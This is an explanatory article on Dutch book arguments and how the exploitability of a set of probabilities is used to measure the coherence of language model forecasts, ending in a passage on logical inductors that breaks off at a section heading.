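# Measuring an AI system's beliefs by how easily a bettor can exploit them

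## Dutch books: when a set of probabilities guarantees a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a person a loss, even though that person considers the odds of each bet fair. The idea comes from the philosophy of probability of the 1920s and 1930s, where it was used to argue about how a reasonable person's beliefs should fit together. Researchers have since used it to test the probabilities that artificial intelligence systems give, especially large language models, which power today's chatbots.

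The usual way to test a forecaster, human or machine, is to collect its probabilities for many events and later compare them with what happened. One common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives.

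Both measures require the actual outcomes, which aren't known yet for forecasts about 2050 and never will be for some questions, such as how a war would have gone had one side surrendered a year earlier. But a researcher can compare forecasts with each other today. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a country will leave a treaty by 2040 and a 20% chance that it will leave by 2050. Leaving by 2040 is one way of leaving by 2050, so it can't be more likely, and at least one of the two numbers is wrong. Dutch books give a general method for finding such inconsistencies.

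### From beliefs to bets

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, written as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. The dollar is the stake, and the amount at which a person values the ticket is her betting price. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek spells out the assumption that connects credences with bets, which is that a person's betting price equals her credence times the stake. Someone with credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads values a one-dollar ticket on heads at 50 cents and a hundred-dollar ticket at 50 dollars. In the simplest version of the assumption, she is equally happy to buy or sell at that price, so her opponent may choose the side of the bet as well as its size.

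Suppose exactly one of two candidates, A and B, will win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance. A bettor sells the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if A wins and one that pays $1 if B wins.

| Winner | Forecaster's ticket on A | Forecaster's ticket on B | Forecaster's total | Bettor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 cents | −60 cents | −20 cents | +20 cents |
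| B | −60 cents | +40 cents | −20 cents | +20 cents |

The forecaster has paid 120 cents for a pair of tickets that will return exactly 100. To make this profit, the bettor needs to know only the forecaster's prices and doesn't need an opinion about the election. If the forecaster had given each candidate 40%, the bettor would have bought both tickets for 80 cents and again made 20 cents. The bettor can't guarantee a profit this way if the two prices add up to exactly a dollar, whether the split is 90/10 or 50/50.

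A set of probabilities is coherent if it fits at least one probability distribution, meaning a way of dividing 100% among everything that could happen. The 60/60 forecast is incoherent because its probabilities add up to 120%.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had the idea first. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", he wrote that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor". He said so only in passing, and Susan Vineberg's survey *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the long debate over what he meant to show. In *La prévision* (1937), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the idea a foundation for probability itself. He identified a person's probabilities with her betting prices, and called those prices "coherent" if no bettor could use them to guarantee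 her a loss. The origin of "Dutch" in "Dutch book" is obscure. Hájek finds the phrase in print by 1955 and treats the story about canny 17th-century Dutch merchants as speculation.

Economists and philosophers use the term "money pump" for a scheme like a Dutch book that exploits preferences instead of beliefs. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap as she trades C for B, B for A, and A for C. She ends up with what she had at the start, minus the fees.

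### The theorem and its converse

De Finetti's theorem covers every finite list of events, including lists where the inconsistency is harder to spot than 60 and 60 adding up to more than 100. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, applies it to language models in roughly this form. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be events, and let p₁, …, pₙ be the forecaster's prices for one-dollar tickets on them, with all the bets placed at the same time. Then no Dutch book exists against these prices if and only if there is a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes under which each pᵢ is the total probability of the outcomes in which Eᵢ happens.

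To see why, let the bettor hold bᵢ tickets on event Eᵢ, where a negative number means that she has sold them. Her profit in a given outcome is the sum, over all the events, of

bᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) if Eᵢ happens, and bᵢ × (0 − pᵢ) if it does not.

A Dutch book is a choice of the numbers b₁, …, bₙ that makes this sum positive in every possible outcome.

If prices are coherent, they match some probability distribution over the outcomes. Under that distribution, a ticket on Eᵢ pays one dollar with probability pᵢ and costs pᵢ dollars, so its expected profit is zero. The bettor's total expected profit is therefore zero, whatever tickets she holds. If she made money in every outcome, her expected profit would be positive, so she must fail to make money in at least one, which means she has no Dutch book.

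This half is the converse Dutch book theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. Hájek complains that philosophers long neglected it, although the whole argument depends on it. If coherent people were also open to sure losses, avoiding such losses would be no reason to become coherent. Hájek compares this to a rule that everyone who breaks eventually dies, which is no reason to obey it because everyone who obeys it dies too.

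The other half, that a bettor can exploit any incoherent prices, is easy to show for violations of a single law of probability. If the forecaster puts a negative price on a ticket, the bettor is paid to take a ticket that can never cost her anything. If the forecaster sells a ticket on a certainty for 95 cents, the bettor buys it and collects the dollar. The remaining law, additivity, says that when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Brian Skyrms, in *Coherence* (1987), illustrates a violation with a bookmaker who trades in promises of a pound of gold. The bookmaker values the promise at one ounce if it depends on a horse called Stewball winning, one ounce if it depends on Molly winning, and four ounces if it depends on either of them winning. A customer buys the two separate promises for two ounces and sells back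 the combined one for four. Whatever she later owes on the promise she sold, she receives on one of those she bought, so she keeps the two-ounce difference.

Forecasts for a short list of events can be incoherent without obviously breaking any of these laws. Suppose one of three candidates will win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance of losing. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, but all three together are not, because exactly two candidates must lose and so the three probabilities must add up to 200%. The bettor buys a ticket on each candidate losing, for 180 cents in total, and collects two dollars whoever wins. A researcher who checked the forecasts only in pairs would miss the inconsistency.

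The general proof is geometric. Each possible outcome is a point with a coordinate for each event, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-candidate election, the outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Coherent prices are weighted averages of the outcomes, which here form the straight line between the two points, where the prices add up to 1. The 60/60 forecaster's prices, (0.6, 0.6), are off that line. Whenever prices lie outside the region of weighted averages, a flat surface can separate them from it. The bettor sets her stakes using the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the region. Every outcome lies further along that direction than the prices do, so she profits whatever happens, in proportion to the extra distance. In the election, the direction is (−1, −1), which means selling one ticket on each candidate, as before.

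The proof assumes a list of possible outcomes, and "whatever happens" means whatever happens on that list. The list is clear for elections and weather, but not for mathematics. A forecaster who gives 50% to an unproved conjecture is open to a sure loss, since the conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but the bettor cannot pick the right side without knowing the answer. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Wlodek Rabinowicz (2014) insists that the exploiter must know no more than the agent, because even a perfectly rational person loses money to someone better informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats 0.5 as a reasonable probability for someone with no clue about a logical truth. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements, meet a weaker standard that limits the bettor to what she can efficiently compute. Andrews avoids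 the difficulty by building the events from a known list of outcomes, so that their logical relations are settled before the model answers.

### Should anyone fear the bettor?

Everyone in this debate accepts the mathematics, but they disagree about whether a person's beliefs are irrational just because a bettor could take that person's money.

Prices that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain. If a generous passer-by buys both tickets from the 60/60 forecaster, the forecaster takes in 120 cents and pays out 100. Hájek used this to construct a mirror-image "Czech Book Argument", which concludes that people ought to violate the laws of probability. His reply to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a sensible agent accepts favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. If someone offers a 50/50 forecaster both tickets at 40 cents each, the forecaster buys them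 and makes 20 cents for certain. Coherent forecasters can therefore make sure gains too, without being exposed to sure losses. This reply would hardly persuade an incoherent person who dealt only with generous bookmakers, but that objection has little force in a test of a forecaster, because the bettor picks the sides and is trying to win.

A person can also refuse to bet, or can reasonably believe that no bettor who would exploit them is nearby. Hájek compares the possibility of being exploited to the possibility of dying painfully on a visit to Venice, which is little reason to stay away. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter addressed such objections in 1976 by imagining forced betting, in which the agent must post prices and an opponent chooses the direction and size of every bet. Incoherent prices look foolish in that situation, and Jackson and Pargetter hoped to extend this conclusion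 to ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the extension, with good reason. What is prudent for a person who is forced to bet doesn't show what she should believe when she is free, and even when forced, she might do best to post prices that differ from her beliefs.

Letting an agent refuse bets, however, can make its beliefs impossible to measure. Hájek describes an agent with separate buying and selling prices who will buy a one-dollar ticket only for nothing and sell one only for the full dollar. This agent is safe from any Dutch book, but its prices reveal nothing about what it believes. A researcher who wants to learn something from a model therefore has to force it to bet, even though forced betting is an odd fiction in the philosophy of human belief. The researcher asks for a single number and treats it as a price at which the bettor may buy or sell.

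The longest-standing objection is that a Dutch book usually needs several bets, and a person may be willing to take each one alone but not all of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has four dollars and needs two for the bus. She might take either of two wagers that cost two dollars each but refuse to take both, since she could lose her bus fare. Placing one bet can also change the chance of winning another. In Hájek's example, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes him likely to lose a bet on her mood.

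Skyrms replies that such cases concern money and goods, whose worth depends on what else a person has. He instead measures payoffs in utility, or how much each outcome is worth to the agent. He defines the sum of two bets as the arrangement whose utility in each outcome is the sum of the two bets' utilities, so neither payoff can change the value of the other. He compares the cases to mixing a quart of water with a quart of alcohol, which makes less than two quarts of liquid but does not refute arithmetic.

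Rabinowicz is not convinced that valuing a package differently from the sum of its parts is a logical mistake. A knife and a fork together are more useful than two knives, even though a knife is more useful than a fork. His narrower conclusion, probably the most defensible one available, is that an agent who reasons competently and wants to be better off will fall for a Dutch book of several bets only if she decides on each bet separately. If she looked at the whole package, she would see the loss and decline. Coherence therefore protects anyone who decides on bets one at a time. A language model that receives each question in a fresh conversation is in this position because it must price each bet without access to the others.

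### The loss as a symptom

Most of these objections are about whether the loss will happen, whether it matters and whether the agent could avoid it. Skyrms instead treats the loss as a symptom of a deeper fault, a reading he finds already in Ramsey, and calls the cunning bettor "a dramatic device". Ramsey's complaint about a person who violates the laws of probability was that her choices would depend on how someone worded the options. In the two-candidate election, owning both tickets is the same as owning a dollar that arrives after the count. The 60/60 forecaster values the two tickets at 120 cents and the dollar at 100 cents, so the forecaster's valuations are inconsistent before anybody trades.

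The reading is much more natural for violations of additivity, where the equivalence is elementary, than for some other violations. Someone who gives Fermat's Last Theorem 90%, not having heard that it has been proved, does not seem to be giving one thing two different values. Hájek asks whether failing to notice that two descriptions are logically equivalent is a contradiction or only a lack of logical omniscience.

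David Christensen, another philosopher, wanted an argument that didn't depend on preferences. In 1996 he suggested that if someone is more confident in P than in "P or Q", the defect is unlikely to lie in her preferences. On his account, beliefs "sanction" certain bets as fair, whether or not the believer would ever place them. To deal with packages of bets, he later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value nothing but money and value every dollar equally. He argued that if a simple agent's beliefs sanction bets that must lose money together, those beliefs are defective, and would be just as defective in anybody else. Vineberg objects to the last step because the simple agent's problem came from her beliefs and preferences combined, and the same beliefs might do no harm with other preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she concludes only that if an agent's credences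 govern how she values her options, incoherence is a defect in that valuation.

A language model has no money to lose, so if the sure loss were the only fault, a Dutch book against the model would reveal nothing wrong. If the sure loss is instead a symptom of inconsistent probabilities, the absence of money is harmless and even convenient. The researcher can place the bets on paper and stipulate that every dollar counts the same, which treats the model's numbers as a simple agent's credences. Vineberg's reservation still applies, because a stated probability, the number that a model gives when asked, may not guide anything the model does, and no theorem about prices can establish that it reflects a belief.

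The test does not need that premise. It relies only on the fact that incoherent answers cannot all come from one probability distribution, which is true whether or not anyone calls incoherence irrational. Andrews builds on this fact. A researcher can check for a Dutch book using only the model's answers, without outcomes or human labels. Because the theorem holds in both directions, a model that passes the full check will pass any other test of coherence on the same answers. Andrews also stresses that coherence is not enough for good behaviour, and a coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong about the world.

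On its own, the theorem establishes only whether a set of probabilities guarantees a loss, not how large the loss is. A forecaster who gives the two candidates 50% and 50.1% is guaranteed a loss, just like the 60/60 forecaster, even though the bettor earns only a tenth of a cent from the same pair of tickets.

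## How to score the size of a guaranteed loss

A forecaster can be incoherent just because its answers are noisy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an election model that puts a candidate's chances at 48% with one random seed and 50% with another. A bettor could buy a ticket at 48 cents, sell it at 50 and keep the difference, but nobody would discard the model for that. Few real forecasters give exactly the same answer every time, so a test that only reports whether a Dutch book exists will fail nearly all of them, including careful ones.

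A yes-or-no test also can't detect a second fault. Finger (2016), in *Practical Reasoning, Inconsistency and Modelling*, gives the example of a forecaster who assigns 60% to a statement and 60% to its negation, then also assigns 10% to a contradiction, which should get 0%. The forecaster is now worse, but the test result is the same. Counting the separate conflicts would show the change, from one to two, but the count doesn't measure how large they are. It is also one for a forecaster whose only mistake is the 10% contradiction, and it rises from zero to one when a forecast of 50% for a statement and 50% for its negation changes to 50% and 50.1%.

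De Bona and Finger (2015) proved in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* that no score, including any refinement of counting conflicts, can meet three requirements at once. The score should be zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent, and small changes in the forecasts should change it only slightly. It should also ignore any forecast that belongs to no minimal conflict, meaning an incoherent group of forecasts that becomes coherent if any one is removed.

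To see why, suppose a forecaster gives three election candidates a 50.1%, 50% and 10% chance of winning. The first two forecasts already conflict, so the 10% belongs to no minimal conflict and the score should be the same without it. Now lower the 50.1% gradually to 50%. The score for the first two candidates must shrink to zero because their forecasts become coherent, but the score for all three must stay above zero because their forecasts still add up to 110%. The two scores would have to be equal until the forecast reaches 50% and then differ, which is impossible if they change gradually. De Bona and Finger therefore weakened the requirement about ignoring forecasts and kept the other two, which a score based on the size of the loss can satisfy.

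### Whose money to count

The size of a loss depends on the size of the bets. The 60/60 forecaster loses 20 cents on one pair of tickets and 20 million dollars on a hundred million pairs. With no limit on stakes, every incoherent forecaster can be made to lose any amount, so the score again shows only whether a forecaster is coherent.

*Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) deals with this by treating each bet as an investment by both sides. When someone buys a one-dollar ticket for 60 cents, the buyer puts 60 cents into a pot, the seller puts in 40, and the winner takes the dollar. The rate of loss is the guaranteed loss divided by the forecaster's total contribution, and the rate of profit is the same amount divided by the bettor's. The 60/60 forecaster puts in 120 cents, the bettor puts in 80, and the forecaster is certain to lose 20, so the rate of loss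 is 20/120, or 1/6, and the rate of profit is 20/80, or 1/4.

These two rates can rank forecasters differently. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999) compares two sets of prices for an election with three candidates, 50/50/50 and 60/70/20, which both add up to 150%. The table adds a forecaster who gives each candidate 20%, and a column that divides the loss by all the money in the pot.

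| Prices (cents) | Loss ÷ forecaster's money | Loss ÷ bettor's money | Loss ÷ all money staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 60, 70, 20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 20, 20, 20 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

Each entry is the highest rate of profit the bettor can guarantee, and she may choose different bets for different columns. If she sells all three tickets to the 60/70/20 forecaster, she earns 50 cents on 150 cents of her own money, a rate of 1/3. She gets a higher rate by selling only the first two tickets, because selling the 20-cent ticket requires 80 cents of her own money. She then puts in 70 cents and is guaranteed a profit of at least 30 cents, a rate of 3/7.

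The 20/20/20 forecaster is the worst of the three by the bettor's rate of profit and the best by the other two measures. The bettor spends only 60 cents to collect a dollar, while the forecaster stakes 240 cents. The theory of Dutch books doesn't establish which rate is correct. A bettor with little capital would care about her rate of profit, and the forecaster would care about the rate of loss. Recent work on language models mostly divides the guaranteed loss by all the money staked, which treats the two sides alike and keeps the mathematics simple.

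### The linear program

One measure of the size of a guaranteed loss is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee when her stakes add up to at most one dollar. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use it in *Dutch Books for Language Models* to score fifteen models' forecasts of stock returns, and call it "arbitrage profit". Andrews, working alone, called it "sure-loss magnitude", and Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, calls it "exploitability".

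To score a guaranteed loss, the researcher first divides the possible outcomes into atoms. Each atom is one possible combination of the listed events happening or not happening. For example, the events "rain tomorrow", "cold tomorrow" and "both" produce four atoms: rain and cold, rain only, cold only, and neither. A grid called the incidence matrix records which events happen in each atom.

| Event | Rain and cold | Rain only | Cold only | Neither |
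|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Write Mᵢⱼ for the entry in row i and column j. With pᵢ as the forecaster's price for event i and bᵢ as the bettor's holding of tickets on it, as before, her profit in atom j is the sum over all events of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). The exploitability of the forecasts is

max over b with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1 of { min over atoms j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) }.

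The inner minimum is the bettor's profit in the atom that is worst for her, and she chooses her stakes to make that profit as large as possible. Standard software can solve this problem once the researcher writes it as a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The researcher adds a variable t for the guaranteed profit, requires the profit in every atom to be at least t, and maximises t. To remove the absolute values, the researcher splits each stake into two non-negative amounts, one bought and one sold, and requires all these amounts to add up to at most one.

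Finger has an example with this structure, in which rain has a probability of 50%, cold 90%, and both together 25%. The first two imply at least a 40% chance of both, so 25% is too low. In the best book, the bettor sells a third of a ticket on rain and a third on cold, and buys a third of a ticket on both together. She takes in (50 + 90 − 25)/3, or about 38.3 cents. She owes a net 33.3 cents if there is rain, cold or both, and nothing otherwise, so she is certain to gain at least 5 cents per dollar staked.

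### Why the profit equals a distance

Exploitability can also be understood without betting, as the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. The distance between two sets is the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event. De Bona and Finger proved a general correspondence between Dutch books and distances, and Andrews and Sarkar give a short proof for this case.

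The proof treats the bet as a game. The bettor chooses her stakes, and then an opponent chooses a probability distribution π over the atoms to minimize her expected profit. If π gives event i probability πᵢ, her expected profit is the sum of bᵢ(πᵢ − pᵢ). An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so the opponent does best by putting all the probability on the bettor's worst atom. The value of the game is therefore the exploitability.

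The value stays the same if the opponent has to choose first, even though moving second usually helps. The minimax theorem guarantees this because the expected profit is linear in both the stakes and the distribution, and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets.

With the opponent's distribution in front of her, the bettor's problem is easy. Each event has a gap πᵢ − pᵢ between the opponent's probability and the forecaster's price, and she earns the sum of her stakes times the gaps. She has one dollar to stake, so she puts all of it on the event with the largest gap, buying if the ticket is too cheap and selling if it is too expensive. She earns exactly that gap. The opponent anticipates this and picks the distribution whose largest gap is smallest, so

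exploitability = min over π of { max over events i of |πᵢ − pᵢ| }.

An exploitability of 0.1 therefore means that the largest difference between the stated probabilities and the closest coherent set is ten percentage points. De Finetti's theorem follows from the formula, because the distance is zero exactly when the stated probabilities are coherent.

For the 60/60 forecaster, the only possible outcomes are "A wins" and "B wins". The bettor sells half of a $1 ticket on each candidate, takes in 60 cents and pays out 50, for a guaranteed profit of 0.1 per dollar staked. No other stakes guarantee more per dollar, because the coherent forecast 50/50 differs from each price by only 0.1. For the 50/50.1 forecaster, the exploitability is 0.0005.

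Other limits on the stakes give other distances. If the bettor can stake up to a dollar on each event separately, she bets a dollar on every gap, and the score becomes the sum of the gaps instead of the largest one. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, uses a weighted version of this sum. Limiting the sum of the squared stakes gives the straight-line distance. Finger's figures for the 60/60 forecaster are 0.2 for the sum, 0.141 for the straight-line distance and 0.1 for the largest gap.

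The choice between the largest gap and the sum matters most when a forecaster has several faults. If the 60/60 forecaster also gives 10% to a contradiction, the sum rises from 0.2 to 0.3, but the largest gap is still 0.1, so the exploitability stays the same. A forecaster whose only fault is giving 12% to a contradiction scores 0.12 on both measures, which is worse than 60/60 by the largest gap but better by the sum. The largest gap is more useful to a researcher looking for the single worst inconsistency, and the sum to one who wants to know how much is wrong overall.

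*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) instead limits the parties' liability and expresses the loss as a fraction of initial wealth. If two predictions that ought to agree differ by at most D on any event, the largest guaranteed loss is D/(1 + D). A difference of 0.2 costs at most a sixth of the starting wealth.

### A bookmaker whose prices move

Paleka and colleagues leave the stakes uncapped and have their bettor trade with a logarithmic market maker, an automated bookmaker that moves its prices against her as she trades. It is based on work by the economist Robin Hanson. If she moves the price of a statement from p to p′, she earns log p′ − log p dollars if the statement is true and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it is false, using natural logarithms. For example, raising a price from 50 to 60 cents earns her 18 cents if the statement is true and costs her 22 cents if it is false.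 The score is the largest total profit she can guarantee by moving the forecaster's prices.

For an event and its negation, the score has an exact formula. Let the forecaster give f to the event and g to its negation. The bettor moves the price of the event to some p and the price of the negation to 1 − p, so that the new prices are coherent. Her profit from both trades is

2 log p − log f − log(1 − g) if the event happens, and

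2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) − log g if it does not.

Raising p increases her profit if the event happens and reduces it if it does not, so the guaranteed amount is largest where the two are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives

score = −2 log( √(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g) ).

If f and g add up to 1, the expression inside the logarithm is f + (1 − f) = 1, so the score is zero. The next table compares this score with the exploitability from the linear program.

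| Event | Negation | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.041 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and both get a linear score of 0.05. The logarithmic score is more than five times as high for (0.89, 0.01) as for (0.5, 0.6), and higher even than for (0.6, 0.6), which misses by 0.2. This is because the answers in (0.89, 0.01) imply that the event has either an 11% or a 1% chance of *not* happening, an elevenfold difference, while those in (0.5, 0.6) imply a 50% or a 40% chance that it happens.

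Paleka and colleagues consider it counterintuitive in many applications to treat these pairs alike. They are right for some decisions. An insurer who charged for a 1% risk when the risk was 11% would soon be bankrupt, but would lose much less by confusing 40% with 50%. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, though, the difference between 89% and 99% hardly matters, so it seems reasonable for the linear score to treat percentage points equally. The logarithmic score also has no upper limit. A forecaster who is certain of both an event and its negation gets an infinite score, compared with 0.5 from the linear program.

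Near the middle of the scale, the logarithmic score is less sensitive to noise. Shrinking the discrepancy tenfold, from (0.5, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.51), divides the linear score by ten and the logarithmic score by about a hundred. Paleka and colleagues still need a cut-off to decide when a forecaster has failed a check. They chose 0.01, roughly the score of (0.5, 0.6), and acknowledge that they had to pick some value.

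Another score measures an inconsistency in standard deviations of a hypothetical forecaster's random error. This forecaster simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. Its error is smaller for probabilities near 0% and 100% than near 50%, so the same discrepancy scores worse there. By this measure, (0.89, 0.01) is about twice as bad as (0.5, 0.6). The logarithmic score also rates (0.89, 0.01) as worse, but by a different amount.

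The same exchange of moves shows that, for questions without conditions attached, the logarithmic score is also a distance to the nearest coherent set. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that depends on the ratios between probabilities, added up over the questions. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) defines incoherence more generally as the smallest loss between the stated probabilities and any coherent set, and gives conditions on the loss function under which exactly one coherent set is nearest. With the sum of the gaps, several coherent sets can be equally near. For the 60/60 forecaster, the coherent forecasts 40/60, 50/50 and 60/40 are all at a distance of 0.2.

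### What the researcher asks

Adding a question can never lower the exploitability or the logarithmic score, because the bettor can always decline to bet on it, but it can easily raise them. A forecaster who answers one question about one uncertain event is coherent whatever the answer, but the same forecaster may score badly after fifty related questions. A score of 0.02 therefore means little without the list of events, and two forecasters' scores are comparable only if both were asked about the same events.

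The score also depends on the logical relations the researcher writes down. Kato notes that leaving out a real relation can only lower the score, since it gives the forecaster more ways to be coherent, while entering a false one can make coherent forecasts look incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives two candidates 45% each and a third 10%. A researcher who forgets the third candidate will calculate a guaranteed profit of 0.05 per dollar staked, but the bettor would lose her whole outlay if that candidate won.

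### Bettors who look at a few statements at a time

A long list of events also makes the calculation difficult. Andrews points out that software can solve the linear program in time that grows only polynomially with the number of events and atoms. But n logically unrelated statements can be true or false in 2ⁿ combinations, each of which is an atom. Ten statements give 1,024 atoms, and fifty give more than a quadrillion. The calculation is easier when the events come from a short list of outcomes, such as four possible ranges for a stock return.

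For arbitrary statements, deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because it includes satisfiability, which is itself NP-complete. If a forecaster gives every statement a probability of 100%, the forecasts are coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together, and deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem. A proposed solution is quick to check because any coherent set of n probabilities fits some distribution that gives positive probability to at most n + 1 atoms, which is short enough to write down. Finger describes solvers that generate atoms only as needed instead of listing them all. These solvers can make larger problems manageable, but they can still be slow in the worst case.

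The alternative is to restrict the bettor. In Dragonevskiy's scheme, she may bet on at most k statements at once, and a recognised rule of inference must connect them. With k = 2, she can compare a statement with its negation or with a rewording of it. With k = 3, she can compare two statements with their conjunction, as in the example of rain and cold. Her best guaranteed profit is then the largest distance from coherence within any permitted group of statements.

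For a fixed k, the computation stays manageable. A hundred statements contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each triple needs a linear program with at most eight atoms. Every book available to a bettor with k = 2 is also available to one with k = 3, so the score never falls as k grows. The test is complete when k equals the number of statements. A positive score at any k proves that the full set is incoherent, but a score of zero at a k below the number of statements doesn't rule out a guaranteed loss at a larger k.

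The forecaster who gives each of three candidates a 60% chance of losing passes every test on pairs but scores 0.067 with k = 3. Larger limits can miss inconsistencies too. Suppose exactly one of eleven candidates will win and a forecaster gives each a 10% chance. Any ten of these forecasts are coherent, because they add up to 100% and the remaining candidate might have no chance. All eleven add up to 110%, so a bettor with no limit can guarantee a profit of 0.009 per dollar staked, while one limited to ten statements can't guarantee any profit.

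In practice, researchers often let the bettor combine bets on only a few statements. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which examines how language models handle evidence, looks for three kinds of Dutch book. They arise when a model gives different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, gives an event a higher probability than a broader event that contains it, or gives an event and its complement probabilities that don't add up to 1. Each needs bets on only two statements. Paleka and colleagues use ten kinds of check, each covering two to four related questions. For logical inductors, the limit is on the bettor's computing time instead of the number of statements, so a bettor can combine any number of bets that it can find quickly enough.

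## Logical inductors: beliefs that no fast betting strategy can exploit

Limiting a bettor to a few statements at a time doesn't help in mathematics, where a single price can allow a sure loss, as with the 50% for an unproved conjecture. Another example is the price of the statement that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. The axioms of arithmetic settle the digit, so a coherent forecaster must give the statement either 100% or 0%. A forecaster who hasn't calculated the digit and says 10% is incoherent.

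No computer can meet this standard for every statement. A program that gave probability 1 to exactly the theorems of arithmetic would decide which statements have proofs, and no program can do that. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements produce numbers that no formula of arithmetic can define, so no program can compute them either. The most natural weakening they find makes the numbers definable but still not computable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that obeying the laws of probability takes computation, so a forecaster with little computing time will break them.

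A bettor who has calculated the digit wins because she knows more, which violates Rabinowicz's rule that an exploiter must be equally informed. The philosophers Ian Hacking (1967) and Ellery Eells (1990) therefore called for a weaker test. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides one by limiting the time the bettor has to compute.

### The market and its traders

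The definition begins with a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each price is the probability the forecaster assigns to a statement. A share in a statement works like the one-dollar tickets on events, and the forecaster must buy or sell it at the listed price.

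A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy determines how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, depending on all the prices up to and including that day's. For example, a trader that can do basic arithmetic might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, spending $2.47 overall. The number of steps a trader takes on day n may grow only polynomially, like n² or n³. Its orders must also vary continuously with prices, so that a tiny change in prices changes them only slightly.

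To measure how well a trader is doing, Garrabrant and colleagues need to value its shares in statements that nobody has proved or refuted. They value these shares in every plausible world. A world labels each statement true or false, and it is plausible on day n if its labels respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and mark every theorem published so far as true. A plausible world may still contain contradictions that nobody has found yet.

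Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total.

| World | Shares of A | Shares of B | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $10 | $10 | +$15 |
| Only A true | $10 | $0 | +$5 |
| Only B true | $0 | $10 | +$5 |
| Neither true | $0 | $0 | −$5 |

Once the deductive process publishes the theorem "A or B", the world where both are false is no longer plausible. The trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world, even if neither A nor B is ever proved individually.

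A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's largest plausible loss is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 onwards it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

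The logical induction criterion is that no trader with polynomial running time exploits the market. A market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

This criterion is more lenient than a ban on Dutch books because it tolerates any finite loss. A trader may take a million dollars from a logical inductor as long as its total winnings have a limit. The criterion is also stricter in one respect, because a Dutch book must make money in every possible outcome, while a trader needs unlimited gains only in some plausible worlds, provided its losses in the others are limited. Suppose the price of a statement falls towards zero although the axioms never refute it. A trader buys one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25, another when it is below 12.5, and so on. It never spends more than a dollar in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit,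 and so does its wealth in the worlds where the statement is true. The price of a statement in a logical inductor therefore can't approach zero unless the axioms refute it.

### Why every price settles down

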